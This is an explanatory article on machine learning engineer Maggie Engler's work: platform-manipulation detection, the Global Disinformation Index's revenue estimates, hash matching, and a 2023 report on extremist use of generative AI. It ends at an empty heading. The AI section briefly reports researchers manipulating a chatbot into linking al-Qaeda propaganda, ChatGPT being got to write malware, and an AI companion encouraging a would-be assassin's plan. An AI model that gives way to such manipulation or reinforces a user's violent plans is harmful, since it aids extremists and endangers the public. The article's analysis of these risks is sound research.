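# Maggie Engler on disinformation, platform manipulation and trust and safety

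## Engler's career and how platforms detect manipulation

Maggie Engler is a machine learning engineer who has spent their career detecting abuse of online services and now works on the safety of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Their background is in trust and safety, the work of writing, enforcing and improving an online service's rules against abuse. Much of this work is content moderation, which means deciding whether to leave a post or account up, label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. A service with hundreds of millions of accounts cannot hire enough people to make all these decisions, so engineers write software that makes some of them automatically and sorts the rest for human reviewers. Engler worked on this kind of software at Twitter from 2020 to 2022.

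### Career

Engler holds bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering from Stanford and started out in computer security. Their *CV* begins with student placements, including one at the US National Security Agency, followed by a year at Cyence, a cyber-risk analysis firm. In September 2018 they joined Duo Security, which makes software for checking logins, and looked for fraudulent login attempts in records of user behaviour. A thief with a stolen password enters the correct password, so the engineer has to check whether the login resembles the account's earlier ones. Finding fake accounts on a social network takes similar reasoning.

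From September to December 2019, while still at Duo, Engler consulted for the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that tries to cut off the income of disinformation sites. Engler was GDI's lead data scientist from January to September 2020, and their work included estimating the sites' advertising revenue. That year they also held a Harvard fellowship on disinformation as a cybersecurity problem. Their biography in the Berkman Klein Center's *2020 Assembly Fellowship* already groups disinformation with harassment and fraud as abuses to reduce with statistics and machine learning.

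Twitter hired Engler in October 2020 as a senior data scientist for platform manipulation, and they were a senior machine learning engineer there from April to November 2022. They then held a short fellowship at the Center for New Data, a nonprofit concerned with protecting democracy. In February 2023 Engler joined the safety team of Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up, and later that year they wrote a report on extremists' use of generative AI. According to Georgetown University's undated faculty page, *Margaret Engler*, they now work at Microsoft AI as a Member of Technical Staff, improving and evaluating the safety of language models. They have also co-written a book on generative AI.

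Outsiders can inspect little of this work. The public record consists of a few signed pieces and GDI reports without a named author. It contains almost nothing about the systems at Twitter, which the CV covers in a single line about tools against spam, abuse and manipulation. Engler's *Selected Works* lists talks at TrustCon, a trust and safety conference, and at the security conference Art into Science, without titles or summaries. The closest thing to a technical account is a chapter on automated systems and AI in the curriculum of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), which credits it to Engler, Jeff Lazarus and James Gresham. The chapter covers practice across the industry rather than what Engler built.

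### What counts as manipulation

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive others. Misinformation is the broader term for false material, whatever the intent. Someone who invents a wrong polling date to stop opponents from voting is spreading disinformation, but a neighbour who believes the date and passes it on is spreading only misinformation.

Platform manipulation is a different kind of offence because it concerns how a message spreads, not whether it is true. Shortly before Engler joined Twitter, the company's Nick Pickles (2020) used its rules to define the term in testimony to Congress as "bulk, aggressive, or deceptive activity" that misleads others and disrupts their experience. Twitter's transparency report for the second half of 2020, now online as X's *Platform Manipulation Blocks* (2021), divides the activity into commercial spam (the most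 common form), artificial amplification (making an account or idea look more popular or controversial than it is) and coordinated activity through multiple or fake accounts.

It can be hard to tell a violation of the rule from ordinary campaigning. In March 2020, Twitter's Yoel Roth said that if many people independently decide to post the same message, that is unlikely to count as spam, but one person who opens several accounts to post it is unfairly amplifying their own voice (Michigan Public, 2020). Twitter suspended about 70 accounts that backed Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign after organisers had posted identical tweets, some of them about an endorsement from Barbra Streisand, according to ITPro's *Twitter bans 70 pro-Bloomberg accounts*. Twitter did not need to decide whether the tweets were true. But campaign workers posting from a script fit neither of Roth's cases, because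 they are separate people who did not each decide independently what to post.

Facebook, now Meta, popularized the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. In its reports on the subject, Meta uses it only for efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. An influence operation is a broader category that covers any organised attempt, often covert, to shift the opinions or behaviour of a target public. Bots selling diet pills manipulate a platform but are not an influence operation. A government can run an influence operation through paid commentators who all post under their own names.

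Twitter rewrote parts of its policy while Engler worked there. Saliou (2022), in *Twitter steps up control on fake accounts*, compared the versions and found that the company had replaced a mention of "fake accounts" with bans on creating accounts in bulk and on automating their creation. The newer wording is easier for engineers to work with, because mass registration leaves traces in server logs and a false identity often doesn't. Saliou also found that Twitter had dropped an explicit assurance for pseudonymous users and people who run parody accounts.

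### From signals to suspension

Detection starts with signals, the measurable traces that an account leaves. Some come from content, such as repeated wording or links to known spam sites. Twitter's *An update on our elections integrity work* (2018) lists stock or stolen profile photos, copied biographies and misleading locations among the factors for judging an account fake.

Engineers can also detect manipulation from how accounts behave. They can check how fast an account posts and at what hours, whether it follows and unfollows people in bulk, and whether several hundred accounts were created in one afternoon from the same internet address or device. A moderator who reads one post at a time can't see these patterns, which is why Engler and their co-authors judge in TSPA's *Uses of Automated Systems* that software may find botnets and fake accounts more accurately than people do.

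Relations between accounts are harder to disguise. Two accounts might share the same link within ten seconds of each other once by chance, but probably not forty times in a week. Software can count such coincidences for every pair of accounts, connect the pairs that have many, and pick out densely connected groups. TSPA's *Common Automation Models* describes a tool of this kind, which clusters similar accounts without using labeled examples. The tool therefore cannot distinguish harmful clusters from harmless ones, so an investigator has to check whether a very large group of near-identical accounts is a coordinated network or, for example, fans of a band on the day of a new album.

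Platforms usually use a supervised classifier to detect individual manipulative accounts. Reviewers label a sample of accounts as manipulative or genuine, and the model learns which combinations of signals go with each label. The quality of the labels limits how well the model can work. Trained moderators supply the best labels. User reports are less reliable, partly because ordinary users do not know the rules in detail and partly because some people file false reports to harass someone.

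The classifier gives each new account a score between 0 and 1, which expresses the model's confidence that the account breaks the rules. The platform then has to choose a threshold for action. In the TSPA chapter, Engler, Lazarus and Gresham sketch a system with two thresholds, in which the platform automatically removes accounts that score above 0.99 and sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to human reviewers. Twitter's standard milder response was the anti-spam challenge, which locked a suspicious account until the holder confirmed a phone number or solved a puzzle. The challenge takes a real owner a minute, but someone running ten thousand accounts has to repeat it for each one.

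The choice of threshold can affect many accounts even when the percentages are small. The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose a service has 200 million accounts, of which 1%, or 2 million, are manipulative.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of manipulative accounts flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Share of genuine accounts flagged | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Manipulative accounts flagged | 1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |
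| Manipulative accounts missed | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 990,000 | 19,800 |
| Genuine accounts as a share of all flagged | 35% | 1.6% |

At the looser setting, the model wrongly flags only one genuine account in 200, yet more than a third of the accounts it flags are genuine. This happens because the base rate, the share of all accounts that are manipulative, is low. If *p* is the base rate, *d* is the share of manipulative accounts the model catches and *f* is the share of genuine accounts it flags by mistake, then the share of flagged accounts that are manipulative is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is 1%, genuine accounts outnumber manipulative ones 99 to 1, so even a small *f* produces many false flags.

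A sensible platform would use both settings, suspending accounts above the stricter threshold and sending those between the two thresholds to human reviewers. In this example, that leaves 1,570,200 accounts to review. At three minutes each, the reviews would take about 78,500 hours, or roughly 40 people working full time for a year. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, the automatic rule would still suspend 19,800 people who did nothing wrong.

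Automated moderation can also make many errors at once. In March 2021, Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis". Engler was working at Twitter then, but the TSPA chapter describes the episode as an outsider would, noting that the exact automation behind it is unknown. A confused human moderator would have got a few dozen cases wrong before someone noticed. Other mistakes are less visible because the model gets the right answer for a bad reason. One example in the chapter is a spam filter that has learned the email-address format used by the biggest current spammer. It performs well until that spammer changes format. Until then, it could also flag other people with similar addresses, though the chapter doesn't mention this.

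Users can appeal in these cases, and platforms tend to automate appeals less than the original decisions, since a second system prone to the same errors would be a poor check on the first. People who appeal often have little to argue with, because companies usually withhold the details of their detection signals, even from honest users, so that spammers cannot work around them.

Spammers adapt to detection. If a classifier has learned that a certain word marks spam, they can post large amounts of harmless, informative text containing that word until the association weakens, then resume advertising. One Arabic-language campaign on Twitter mixed its advertisements for Viagra and hair treatments into good-quality content in this way. Other spammers flood the appeals queue or report innocent accounts en masse. A model's accuracy therefore declines over time, so the team has to keep collecting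 labels and retraining it.

### Hash matching and privacy

Platforms can detect some prohibited material without such guesswork because someone has already identified it. Hash matching finds copies of known files by comparing short digital fingerprints, called hashes. Its best-known use is against child sexual abuse material. Engler (2021) explained and defended the method in *New EU Privacy Rule May Complicate Moderation of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. European Union privacy rules forbade monitoring personal communications without a court order, and Engler feared that Facebook and others would stop scanning altogether.

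A clearinghouse keeps a collection of files that platforms and police have confirmed as abuse material, with a hash for each. When a user uploads a picture, the platform computes its hash and looks for it in the clearinghouse's list. Engler argued that this deserves different treatment from other monitoring because it is accurate and protects privacy. Companies and police agree on what counts as abuse material, unlike hate speech, and Engler called the technology "nearly 100% precise", whereas a model that looks for adults grooming children in chats will probably never be perfect because it lacks context. A hash also works in one direction only, much as a phone book makes it easy to find a number from a name but very hard to find a name from a number. No employee has to look at a picture unless it matches, so Engler considered hashing more protective of privacy than any other form of moderation.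 Engler saw scanning emails for advertising as a different activity that the law should not treat the same way as hashing.

The privacy argument is weaker than it looks because it combines the properties of two kinds of hash, which the chapter Engler later co-wrote for TSPA distinguishes. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. It reveals nothing about the file, but it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, gives similar pictures similar hashes, so it can catch a resized copy. But it can reveal information about the picture, and it is easier to attack because a person can craft an innocent-looking file whose hash matches that of a prohibited one and trick someone else into posting it. Engler's article credits image scanning with the perceptual hash's ability to catch altered copies, but explains its secrecy with the example of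 stored passwords, which applies to cryptographic hashes. A platform that wants to catch altered copies has to give up some of that secrecy. Even so, a perceptual hash exposes less than human review, in which a stranger reads one's messages.

A system with high precision, meaning that most of its matches are correct, can also miss a lot of material. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video within days. Its automated systems stopped 1.2 million of them at upload, but the other 300,000 were posted before it removed them. Users had made more than 800 distinct edits of the footage, and according to TSPA, YouTube admitted that watermarks and changes of size had made detection harder. Footage of an attack also has legitimate uses, in news reports or as evidence of a crime, and a fingerprint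 cannot distinguish these from propaganda. Known child abuse material has effectively no legitimate uses, which is much of why hashing suits it so well.

A list of known files also cannot contain a picture that someone took yesterday. In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026) describes matching alongside separate tools for new images and for grooming, and asks for redress when any of them gives a wrong result. Dan Sexton is chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that campaigns for detection, but he grants that no single method is enough. A computer also has to read a file before it can hash it, a step that Engler's article does not mention, and end-to-end encryption allows only the sender and the recipient to read the file. IWF's *How Upload Prevention Protects Children Online* (2025) proposes checking the file on the user's own device before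 encryption. Critics reply that a phone that can check for files on one forbidden list can also check for files on another.

Engler got what they wanted on the legal question in 2021, when the EU passed a temporary exemption that let companies keep scanning voluntarily. In March 2026 the IWF warned that the exemption was about to lapse, and in June Sexton was still complaining that voluntary detection in messaging services had no clear legal framework.

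The clearinghouse works because companies tell one another what they have found. Engler (2021) calls for the same openness about break-ins in her other article for Tech Policy Press, *SolarWinds Hack Signals Necessity of Federal Breach Notification Law*. Hackers linked to Russia had entered at least 200 organisations through an update to widely used network software. The victims learned of it because one of them, the security company FireEye, disclosed its own breach, although no federal law required it to. State laws depended on harm to residents, often through the loss of personal data, so a company that found foreign spies in its network could legally tell no one. Engler thought it practically impossible to prevent every such attack and wanted a federal duty to disclose, so that other victims could start looking sooner. Congress partly did this in March 2022, with an act on incident reporting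 by operators of critical infrastructure.

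## Estimating what advertising pays disinformation sites, 2019 to 2020

Before Engler worked on fake accounts at Twitter, they worked on how disinformation is funded. GDI held that much disinformation exists because it earns advertising income, and that there would be less of it without that income. Melford and Fagan (2019), in *Cutting the Funding of Disinformation*, divided its producers into governments, firms that run influence campaigns for hire, trolls who gather around a cause, and people who only want clicks.

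The argument best fits people who only want clicks, such as a Ukrainian man who lived off at least seven fake local news sites aimed at Quebec. Together the sites could have earned about $1,300 a month, four times the average Ukrainian salary. Google closed their shared advertising account when a Canadian journalist exposed the scheme.

Governments fit it worst, since they often don't need advertising income. Melford and Fagan reply that all these groups amplify one another's stories, so cutting off the commercial sites would weaken the political ones too. That is plausible, but an estimate of what a site earns can't show why someone runs it. RT, a Russian state broadcaster, appears in GDI's studies throughout 2019 and 2020 and would presumably continue without advertisements. *The spread and impact of disinformation* (Steffen, Kroon and Wiewiorra, 2025) also calls programmatic advertising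 a primary, though often inadvertent, source of money for disinformation, but lists geopolitical and ideological motives alongside profit.

In 2020, Engler and their colleague Lucas Wright led a student project to build models that recognise coronavirus disinformation. The project summary in the University of Washington eScience Institute's *Identifying Coronavirus Disinformation on Websites* states GDI's view: "To reduce disinformation, we need to disrupt its funding."

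### How the money reaches a site

Programmatic advertising is the automated buying and selling of advertising space on websites. When a reader opens a page, a script on the page can offer the space to several advertising exchanges at once, which is known as header bidding. In each exchange, software bids on behalf of advertisers, using whatever data it has about the reader. The highest bidder's advertisement appears on the page. The whole auction takes about 150 milliseconds, according to Melford and Fagan.

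Advertisers buy access to a kind of reader and often don't know which site the reader was on. In June 2019, GDI took a screenshot of an Audi ad on RT. It later found an ad for Amnesty International on NewsFront, a known disinformation outlet, beside a story claiming that the United States was blaming Russia for the coronavirus.

Advertisers usually pay by CPM, the price of a thousand ad impressions. Exchanges and other intermediaries each take a cut, so the site receives only part of what the advertiser pays. Melford and Fagan cite an estimate that online news publishers receive about 40% of what advertisers spend, or as little as 28% after allowing for fraud.

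### The $235 million estimate

Engler should not get the credit for GDI's best-known estimate, $235 million a year, because it was public before they began consulting for GDI in September 2019. GDI's Danny Rogers discussed it on CNN that August, according to MediaPost's *'Problematic' Ads Fund $235 Million On Disinformation Sites* (2019). Engler could have helped with the final report in September, which has no named author. Their *Selected Works* states that they were responsible for GDI's revenue estimates "from end-to-end", but it names only two reports, both from 2020.

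They did inherit the method, which the Global Disinformation Index's *The Quarter Billion Dollar Question* (2019) describes. GDI started with about 20,000 domains that fact-checkers, newspapers and other groups had flagged for disinformation, then sampled over 1,700 that several organisations had flagged.

GDI had no access to the sites' own visitor counts, so it estimated traffic from each site's rank on Alexa, a web-analytics service. It fitted an exponential curve to a small number of sites that had published their traffic, some ranked near the top and some far down, and used the curve to estimate monthly page views for any rank. An exponential curve suits the general pattern, in which a few sites get most of the visits, but with so few known points the estimate for any one site could be far off.

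GDI then multiplied the page views by a CPM of $0.70. It applied this price to a thousand page views rather than a thousand impressions, which amounts to counting one advertisement per page. If *V* is a site's monthly page views, its yearly income is

12 × (*V* / 1,000) × $0.70.

To divide the money among exchanges, GDI recorded which outside servers each page contacted and matched them to advertising companies, using the lists in ad-blocking software. It couldn't see who won each auction, so it assumed that every exchange taking part was equally likely to have won.

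A site with 1 million page views a month would earn $700 a month, or $8,400 a year. If four exchanges bid for its ad space, GDI attributes $175 a month to each, though one exchange might have won nearly every auction. The assumption of equal chances therefore affects how much of the money GDI attributes to Google or Amazon, but not the total.

The total is proportional to the CPM. GDI noted that other studies had put the market average as high as $2.80 and that some sites might get as little as $0.01. With the same traffic, a CPM of $0.01 would give about $3.4 million a year, and $2.80 would give $940 million. GDI used $0.70, and the report contains no measurement of what these sites were paid.

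Even at face value, $235 million is only about a quarter of 1% of worldwide programmatic spending, which GDI put at over $89.5 billion a year. An exchange could drop every site on the list without losing much revenue.

The money was also spread very unevenly. Google served 70% of the domains in the sample but accounted for only 37% of the estimated revenue, because many of the sites it served had few visitors. Criteo, a French advertising company, served 4% of the domains and accounted for 22% of the revenue. A handful of big sites produced most of Criteo's share, which matters for GDI's next step, scaling the sample up to all 20,000 domains.

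### The 2020 reports

The first report to name Engler is the Global Disinformation Index's *Research Brief* on Europe from March 2020, which lists Craig Fagan and Wright as authors and Engler and Wright as researchers. It estimates the income of disinformation sites in Europe at over $76 million a year, $48 million of it through Google. GDI used the brief to press the European Commission to set measurable targets. Google had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, which commits companies to reducing the advertising income of such sites.

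The method was the same as in 2019, except for one change in the scaling. GDI examined about 1,400 sites, but the total covers an estimated 14,000, the European share of a database that had grown to 70,000 sites. If GDI scaled in simple proportion, the sites it examined earned about $7.6 million. Scaling the global figure in the same way would have raised it from $235 million to over $820 million just because the database had grown. GDI instead promised new global figures.

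The Global Disinformation Index's *Why is ad tech paying US$25 million to COVID-19 disinfo sites?* (2020), also listed in Engler's *Selected Works*, followed in July. GDI analysed 480 English-language sites with a lot of COVID-19 conspiracy content between January and June and, no longer extrapolating to other sites, projected that those sites alone would earn $25 million in 2020. According to MediaPost's *Amazon, Google Unknowingly Funding COVID Conspiracy Sites*, about $19 million of this came through Google, $2.6 million through OpenX and $1.7 million through Amazon. GDI counted one advertisement per page, though most of the sites carried two or three. The pandemic added some uncertainty, because people at home were reading more news while advertisers were spending less.

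In October, just after Engler left, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) changed how it chose sites. Its *How can advertisers disrupt disinformation?* (2020) describes topic models that searched tens of thousands of sites for hostile narratives and picked the 519 with the most. GDI stated that the models could tell disinformation from credible coverage of the same topic with over 90% accuracy. At 90%, a site with 1,000 sound articles on vaccines could still get 100 false hits. GDI required at least 15 hits per site and also considered what share of the site's output they made up, which should help keep such sites off the list.

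Only 189 of the 519 sites carried advertising, and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) estimated that they earned nearly $350,000 a month from it. The *GDI Primer* (2020) on the US election, published the same month, estimated that nearly 200 sites, apparently from the same 519, earned over $1 million a month. The lower figure may cover only pages about COVID-19, white supremacy and antisemitism, but GDI's wording is unclear.

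The table compares the main estimates. Each average in the last column is the yearly total divided by the number of sites it covers.

| Estimate | Sites examined | Sites in the total | Estimated income | Average per site per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019, worldwide | over 1,700 | 20,000 | $235 million a year | $11,750 |
| March 2020, Europe | about 1,400 | about 14,000 | $76 million a year | $5,400 |
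| July 2020, COVID-19 | 480 | 480 | $25 million for 2020 | $52,000 |
| October 2020, US election | nearly 200 | nearly 200 | over $1 million a month | over $60,000 |

### Whether the totals are minimums

GDI described its totals as lower bounds, plausibly, because it counted one advertisement per page and left out payments for clicks. The European report also left out articles that people read inside Facebook or Twitter. For comparison, GDI's 2019 report cites an analysis by the advertising-data company Adbeat, which found that a fake ABC News site earned about $500,000 in six months.

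GDI's method does not fully support its claim to have adopted the most conservative assumption at each step. It called $0.70 a market average and reported prices as low as $0.01. Many advertisers avoid controversial pages, so these sites could well have earned less than the average site.

The extrapolation is a bigger problem. A widely read site is more likely to be flagged by several organisations, so the sample probably contained a disproportionate share of popular sites. If GDI scaled in proportion to the number of sites, the 1,700 sites in the sample earned about $20 million in total. If the remaining 18,300 earned only a tenth as much each, the total for all 20,000 would be about $41 million instead of $235 million. The one-tenth is invented, but the table suggests differences of this size are realistic, since the COVID-19 sites, which GDI chose partly for their high traffic, earned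 almost ten times as much on average as the European ones.

The total may also be what advertisers spent rather than what the sites received. GDI wrote of sums paid to disinformation sites, but a CPM is normally the price an advertiser pays. If $0.70 was that price, and these sites kept the same 40% as other online publishers, they received about $94 million of the $235 million. If they kept 28%, they received about $66 million.

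So the 2019 total could be too low or too high, and the report doesn't show which. The COVID-19 figure is more reliable because GDI examined every site in it, though the traffic and prices are still estimates. People have continued to use the 2019 total. The Carter Center's *The Disinformation Economy* (2024) cited $235 million as what disinformation sites make annually, five years after GDI calculated it for one particular list of sites.

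### Google's objection

Google dismissed the July 2020 report. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that GDI had not defined disinformation and that its revenue calculations were neither transparent nor realistic (Price, 2020, *Google and Amazon are Funneling Money to Conspiracy Sites, Study Says*). ThePrint's *Google, Amazon funnel over $20 million to sites spreading coronavirus conspiracies* reported that GDI had sent its findings to Google, Amazon and OpenX and received no formal response.

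The complaint about definitions is partly right. GDI did define "to disinform" in 2019, as purposely or maliciously misleading people with inaccurate information. But for its 2019 and European estimates it relied on lists from other organisations, which had their own criteria. It also kept the full lists private because some of the data belonged to others, so outsiders could follow the calculations but not reproduce them.

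Google was much better placed to correct the figures than anyone outside the industry. GDI had acknowledged in 2019 that only the exchanges knew which auctions they had won and what they had paid, and had invited them to help refine the estimates. The spokesperson's quoted reply contains no alternative figure.

Google's large share of the business is easier to confirm than the dollar amounts. AdVerif.AI, an Israeli start-up, visited 1,000 questionable sites ten times a day for two months and recorded the ads that appeared. Google had placed 69% of the ads that appeared next to false stories about COVID-19, AdExchanger reported in *Parsing the fog of war that is COVID-19 misinformation online*, calling this unsurprising given Google's market share. Press Gazette reported in *Google enables Covid-19 disinformation sites to make money, report finds* that 61% of the highest-ranking junk news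 sites used Google Ads, as did 59% of the top professional news sites. Google seems to have served disinformation sites mainly because its ad services were so widely used.

Under stricter rules that took effect on 18 August 2020, Google would remove advertisements from pages that promoted coronavirus conspiracy theories and cut off whole sites that did so often, according to EU DisinfoLab. In October, GDI found that Google still supplied advertisements to almost 60% of the worst sites GDI had identified.

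### The dispute over GDI's ratings

GDI also rates news outlets by their risk of spreading disinformation, and most of the later controversy is about these ratings. Critics have accused GDI of political bias, according to Wikipedia's *Global Disinformation Index*, and the election primer helps explain why. It names Breitbart, The Western Journal and The Epoch Times, all conservative, as the American sites with the most election disinformation. Its lowest-risk national outlets include NPR, The New York Times and The Washington Post, but also The Wall Street Journal.

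The contrast doesn't prove bias, since the conservative sites may have published more falsehoods about the election. The contrast also comes from two separate procedures, because software picked the high-risk sites and people assessed the low-risk ones. For the low-risk sites, two researchers read articles without seeing the site's name, checked each outlet's editorial safeguards, and drew on a survey of about 1,000 readers from across the political spectrum.

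GDI's definition is more open to challenge. The Global Disinformation Index's *About Us* now defines disinformation as a story that sets readers against its subject, usually an at-risk group or an institution. The story can include facts taken out of context. Hostility to an institution is sometimes justified, so assessors have to make judgements that people with different politics will dispute. GDI replies that it is apolitical and that its work gives advertisers a choice. Fagan had already made the point about choice in DW's *Study* (2020), saying that blocklists are "not censorship" because companies may decide what they fund.

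The ratings measure how reliable an outlet is, whereas the revenue estimates measure how much the sites on a given list earn. Bias in the ratings would not affect the 2019 or European totals, which were based on other organisations' lists. Engler's *CV* mentions measuring revenue and detecting disinformation narratives, but not the human ratings.

The two were close commercially, though. Peer39, which sells data to advertisers, offered GDI's assessments for $0.15 per thousand impressions, and its sales sheet links to the COVID-19 revenue report. GDI now estimates that it and its partners have redirected about $200 million a year away from high-risk news sites. The estimate does not measure whether those sites then published less disinformation.

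In December 2025, more than five years after Engler left the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), the US State Department barred its chief executive, Clare Melford, and four other Europeans from entering the country. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the anti-disinformation activists among them leading figures of a "global censorship-industrial complex", as Nate Raymond reported for Reuters. GDI's list of publications includes Melford's response, a post whose title calls giving advertisers a choice "Free Market Capitalism, not Censorship".

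A coalition of technology researchers challenged the policy behind the bans in court. On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg blocked enforcement of the policy while the case continues, according to the Global Disinformation Index's *A milestone for GDI's free speech* (2026). The court found that the policy probably violates the First Amendment because it targets research and advocacy based on their viewpoint, as the plaintiffs' lawyers explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026).

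## The 2023 report on generative AI and extremism

In September 2023, seven months after joining Inflection AI, Engler published *Considerations of the Impacts of Generative AI on Online Terrorism and Extremism*, a report on how extremists might use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or code on request. It appeared through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit founded in 2017 and led by technology companies. GIFCT helps its members keep terrorists and violent extremists off their services. Its best-known tool is a shared database of hashes, so when one company finds a propaganda video, the others can look for copies.

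GIFCT's Red Team Working Group did something closer to forecasting than to a red team's usual work of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to Thorley (2023), in *GIFCT Red Team Working Group*, experts from technology companies, civil society and government looked at generative AI, social media, decentralised networks, end-to-end encryption and 3D printing, and tried to project about two years ahead. Engler wrote the paper on AI in collaboration with the group, drawing on news stories, company announcements and other people's demonstrations. It contains no original experiments or probabilities, and many of its forecasts are worded with "could", which makes them hard to prove wrong. The projection period ran to autumn 2025, so the forecasts can now be compared with later evidence.

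Engler thought the dangers were old: determined people mislead others, and vulnerable people come across hateful ideas online. "What is changed by generative AI is the economics," they wrote. Extremists would be able to make better material faster and for less money.

A propagandist has to make the material, get it past moderators and reach people it might persuade. AI makes the first step nearly free, which matters most if the cost of production was the obstacle. If the obstacle was moderation or reaching the right people, propaganda could become much cheaper without becoming much more effective. Most of the later disagreement is about which step was the obstacle.

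### Propaganda

Making a convincing deepfake once took hundreds of pictures of the target and a lot of manual editing, but by 2023 a written description was enough. Engler's example was the fake photo of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket, which many Twitter users believed was real that March. Voices had become just as easy to fake. The start-up ElevenLabs announced $2 million in funding for its text-to-voice tool in January 2023, and little more than a week later users of the message board 4chan were using it to make fake recordings of celebrities saying hateful things. In one, a copy of Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*.

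Fakes also help people incriminated by genuine recordings, who can now claim that the recordings are fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". A liar can benefit without making a deepfake, as long as the public knows that deepfakes exist.

The report's most specific warning is about hash matching. Even a perceptual hash tolerates only small changes, and someone with an image generator can make a hundred versions of a poster that carry the same message but look quite different, so removing one leaves the others in place. *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?* (Wells, 2024), an otherwise sceptical study, also took this risk seriously, but noted that platforms have other tools, including software that looks for text similar to known propaganda.

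In *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief, GIFCT staff members Saltman and Gilmour (2025) mention footage of the Christchurch attack in which someone had covered the victims with cartoon characters to get past detection. They add that GIFCT's members were already seeing such altered and synthetic material before generative AI was widely used. So AI has made an existing technique easier, as Engler's argument would predict, but the brief has no figures for how much more material now gets through.

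Engler also thought language models could "virtually eliminate" another barrier for extremist groups, the difficulty of finding skilled translators. By November 2023, an Islamic State supporter had already used AI to turn an Arabic speech into Arabic, Indonesian and English text, according to Wells. Language models can also help moderators, because they can learn to recognise extremist text from fewer examples than older software needed. They are less helpful in languages such as Urdu and Amharic, which are scarce in the training data.

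That case comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a United Nations-backed initiative that has archived over 5,000 AI-made items from extremist sources. The archive shows that extremists tried the technology early, but not how many people saw the items or what share of all propaganda they made up. Tech Against Terrorism described extremists' use in 2023 as "in its experimental phase".

Almost exactly two years after Engler's report, Wells (2025) found in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* that adoption had been slow and haphazard. Wells found little sign that extremist material had surged or that AI-made propaganda affected its audience more than conventional propaganda. Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan made news bulletins with an AI presenter in spring 2024, but they never became routine. Far-right extremists used AI images more widely, yet AI content appeared in only about 2% of the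 posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025.

According to Wells, organised criminals adopted the same tools much faster, using them for fraud, fake identity documents and sexual abuse images. The tools are often free and easy to use, so a lack of money or skill can't explain the whole difference. A likelier explanation, which supports Engler's argument, is that a fraudster earns money from each additional victim and so gains directly when scams become cheaper, while a propagandist who already has more posters than readers gains very little from another thousand.

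The situation may have changed since Wells's assessment, according to two publications from autumn 2026, a year later. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* describes younger jihadist supporters embracing AI-generated propaganda. Czerwinsky and Macdonald's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* calls AI use "increasingly embedded" in violent extremism. Greater use of AI would fit Engler's forecast, though it wouldn't show that the propaganda works better.

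Saltman and Gilmour cite Engler's report, among other sources, for the statement that extremists "are now able" to produce more and better propaganda. Engler had written that they *will* be able to, so Saltman and Gilmour present a forecast as a current fact. In the same brief, they call for research that compares extremists' use of AI with similar activity using other tools. Supporting the claim about economics requires this comparison, which a collection of examples can't provide.

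### Recruitment

The recruitment forecast is based on how extremists already used bots. A bot posts prewritten messages to attract followers, and when someone replies, a person takes over the account and continues the conversation. People in the field sometimes call this combination a cyborg. A human recruiter can keep up only so many conversations. Engler pointed out that a chatbot could handle these conversations too, and might build relationships with many isolated sympathisers at once.

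The report listed two obstacles to such an operation. It would take some technical skill, and the account's metadata might still expose it even though the messages would read like a person's. The second point comes directly from work against platform manipulation. Metadata helps less on private messaging services, where the platform has less information, or on a group's own website, which no platform monitors.

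Wells doubted in 2024 that most terrorist groups could build such a recruiter. He also raised a security problem that Engler hadn't considered, which is that a group recruiting through a chatbot may not know who stores the conversations. The report of GIFCT's next working group on AI, GIFCT (2025), also ranks recruitment low, as less prevalent than attack planning and radicalisation. It describes using AI to find people who might be receptive more than using it to talk to them. The ratings rest on expert judgement and known cases rather than a count of cases.

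Saltman and Gilmour's examples are weak evidence here too. In one, researchers manipulated a chatbot until it supplied a link to al-Qaeda propaganda. That shows the chatbot can be manipulated, but not whether al-Qaeda recruits this way.

Chatbots can also encourage violence without a recruiter, and this danger is better documented. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested a 19-year-old man with a loaded crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he planned to kill the Queen. In the two weeks before, as Wells recounts, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion, some of which supported his plan. No extremist group had set this up. Engler's report treats chatbots as tools that groups use on other people, so it leaves out people who talk themselves into violence with a commercial product, although the Windsor case was already known when Engler wrote. By 2025 GIFCT was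 warning that companion chatbots with memory could reinforce a user's violent views over time.

### Malware

Engler was most cautious about hacking. Researchers at the security firm CyberArk had got ChatGPT to write and then vary malicious code, and Engler expected language models to make scam emails more convincing, which might bring extremist groups some income. But terrorists' record as hackers was modest. They had defaced the websites of some Australian businesses and broadcast a pro-Islamic State song on Swedish radio. Their most prominent success, taking over the Twitter and YouTube accounts of US Central Command, probably resulted from a weak password. Engler thought an unskilled person would gain little for now, since the same code was available on online forums, but that this could change as models improved.

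Wells agreed and added that motive matters too. Cyberattacks are common, and it is hard to prove who carried one out, so a group that wants publicity gets less from hacking than from a bombing and may have little use for better hacking tools.

The forecast about extremists and the expectation that the models would improve have both held up. By 2025, according to Wells, AI had lowered the skill criminals needed for several kinds of cybercrime. Engler's reassurance that forums offered the same help therefore looks out of date, but the doubt about motive still applies.

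### Attack planning

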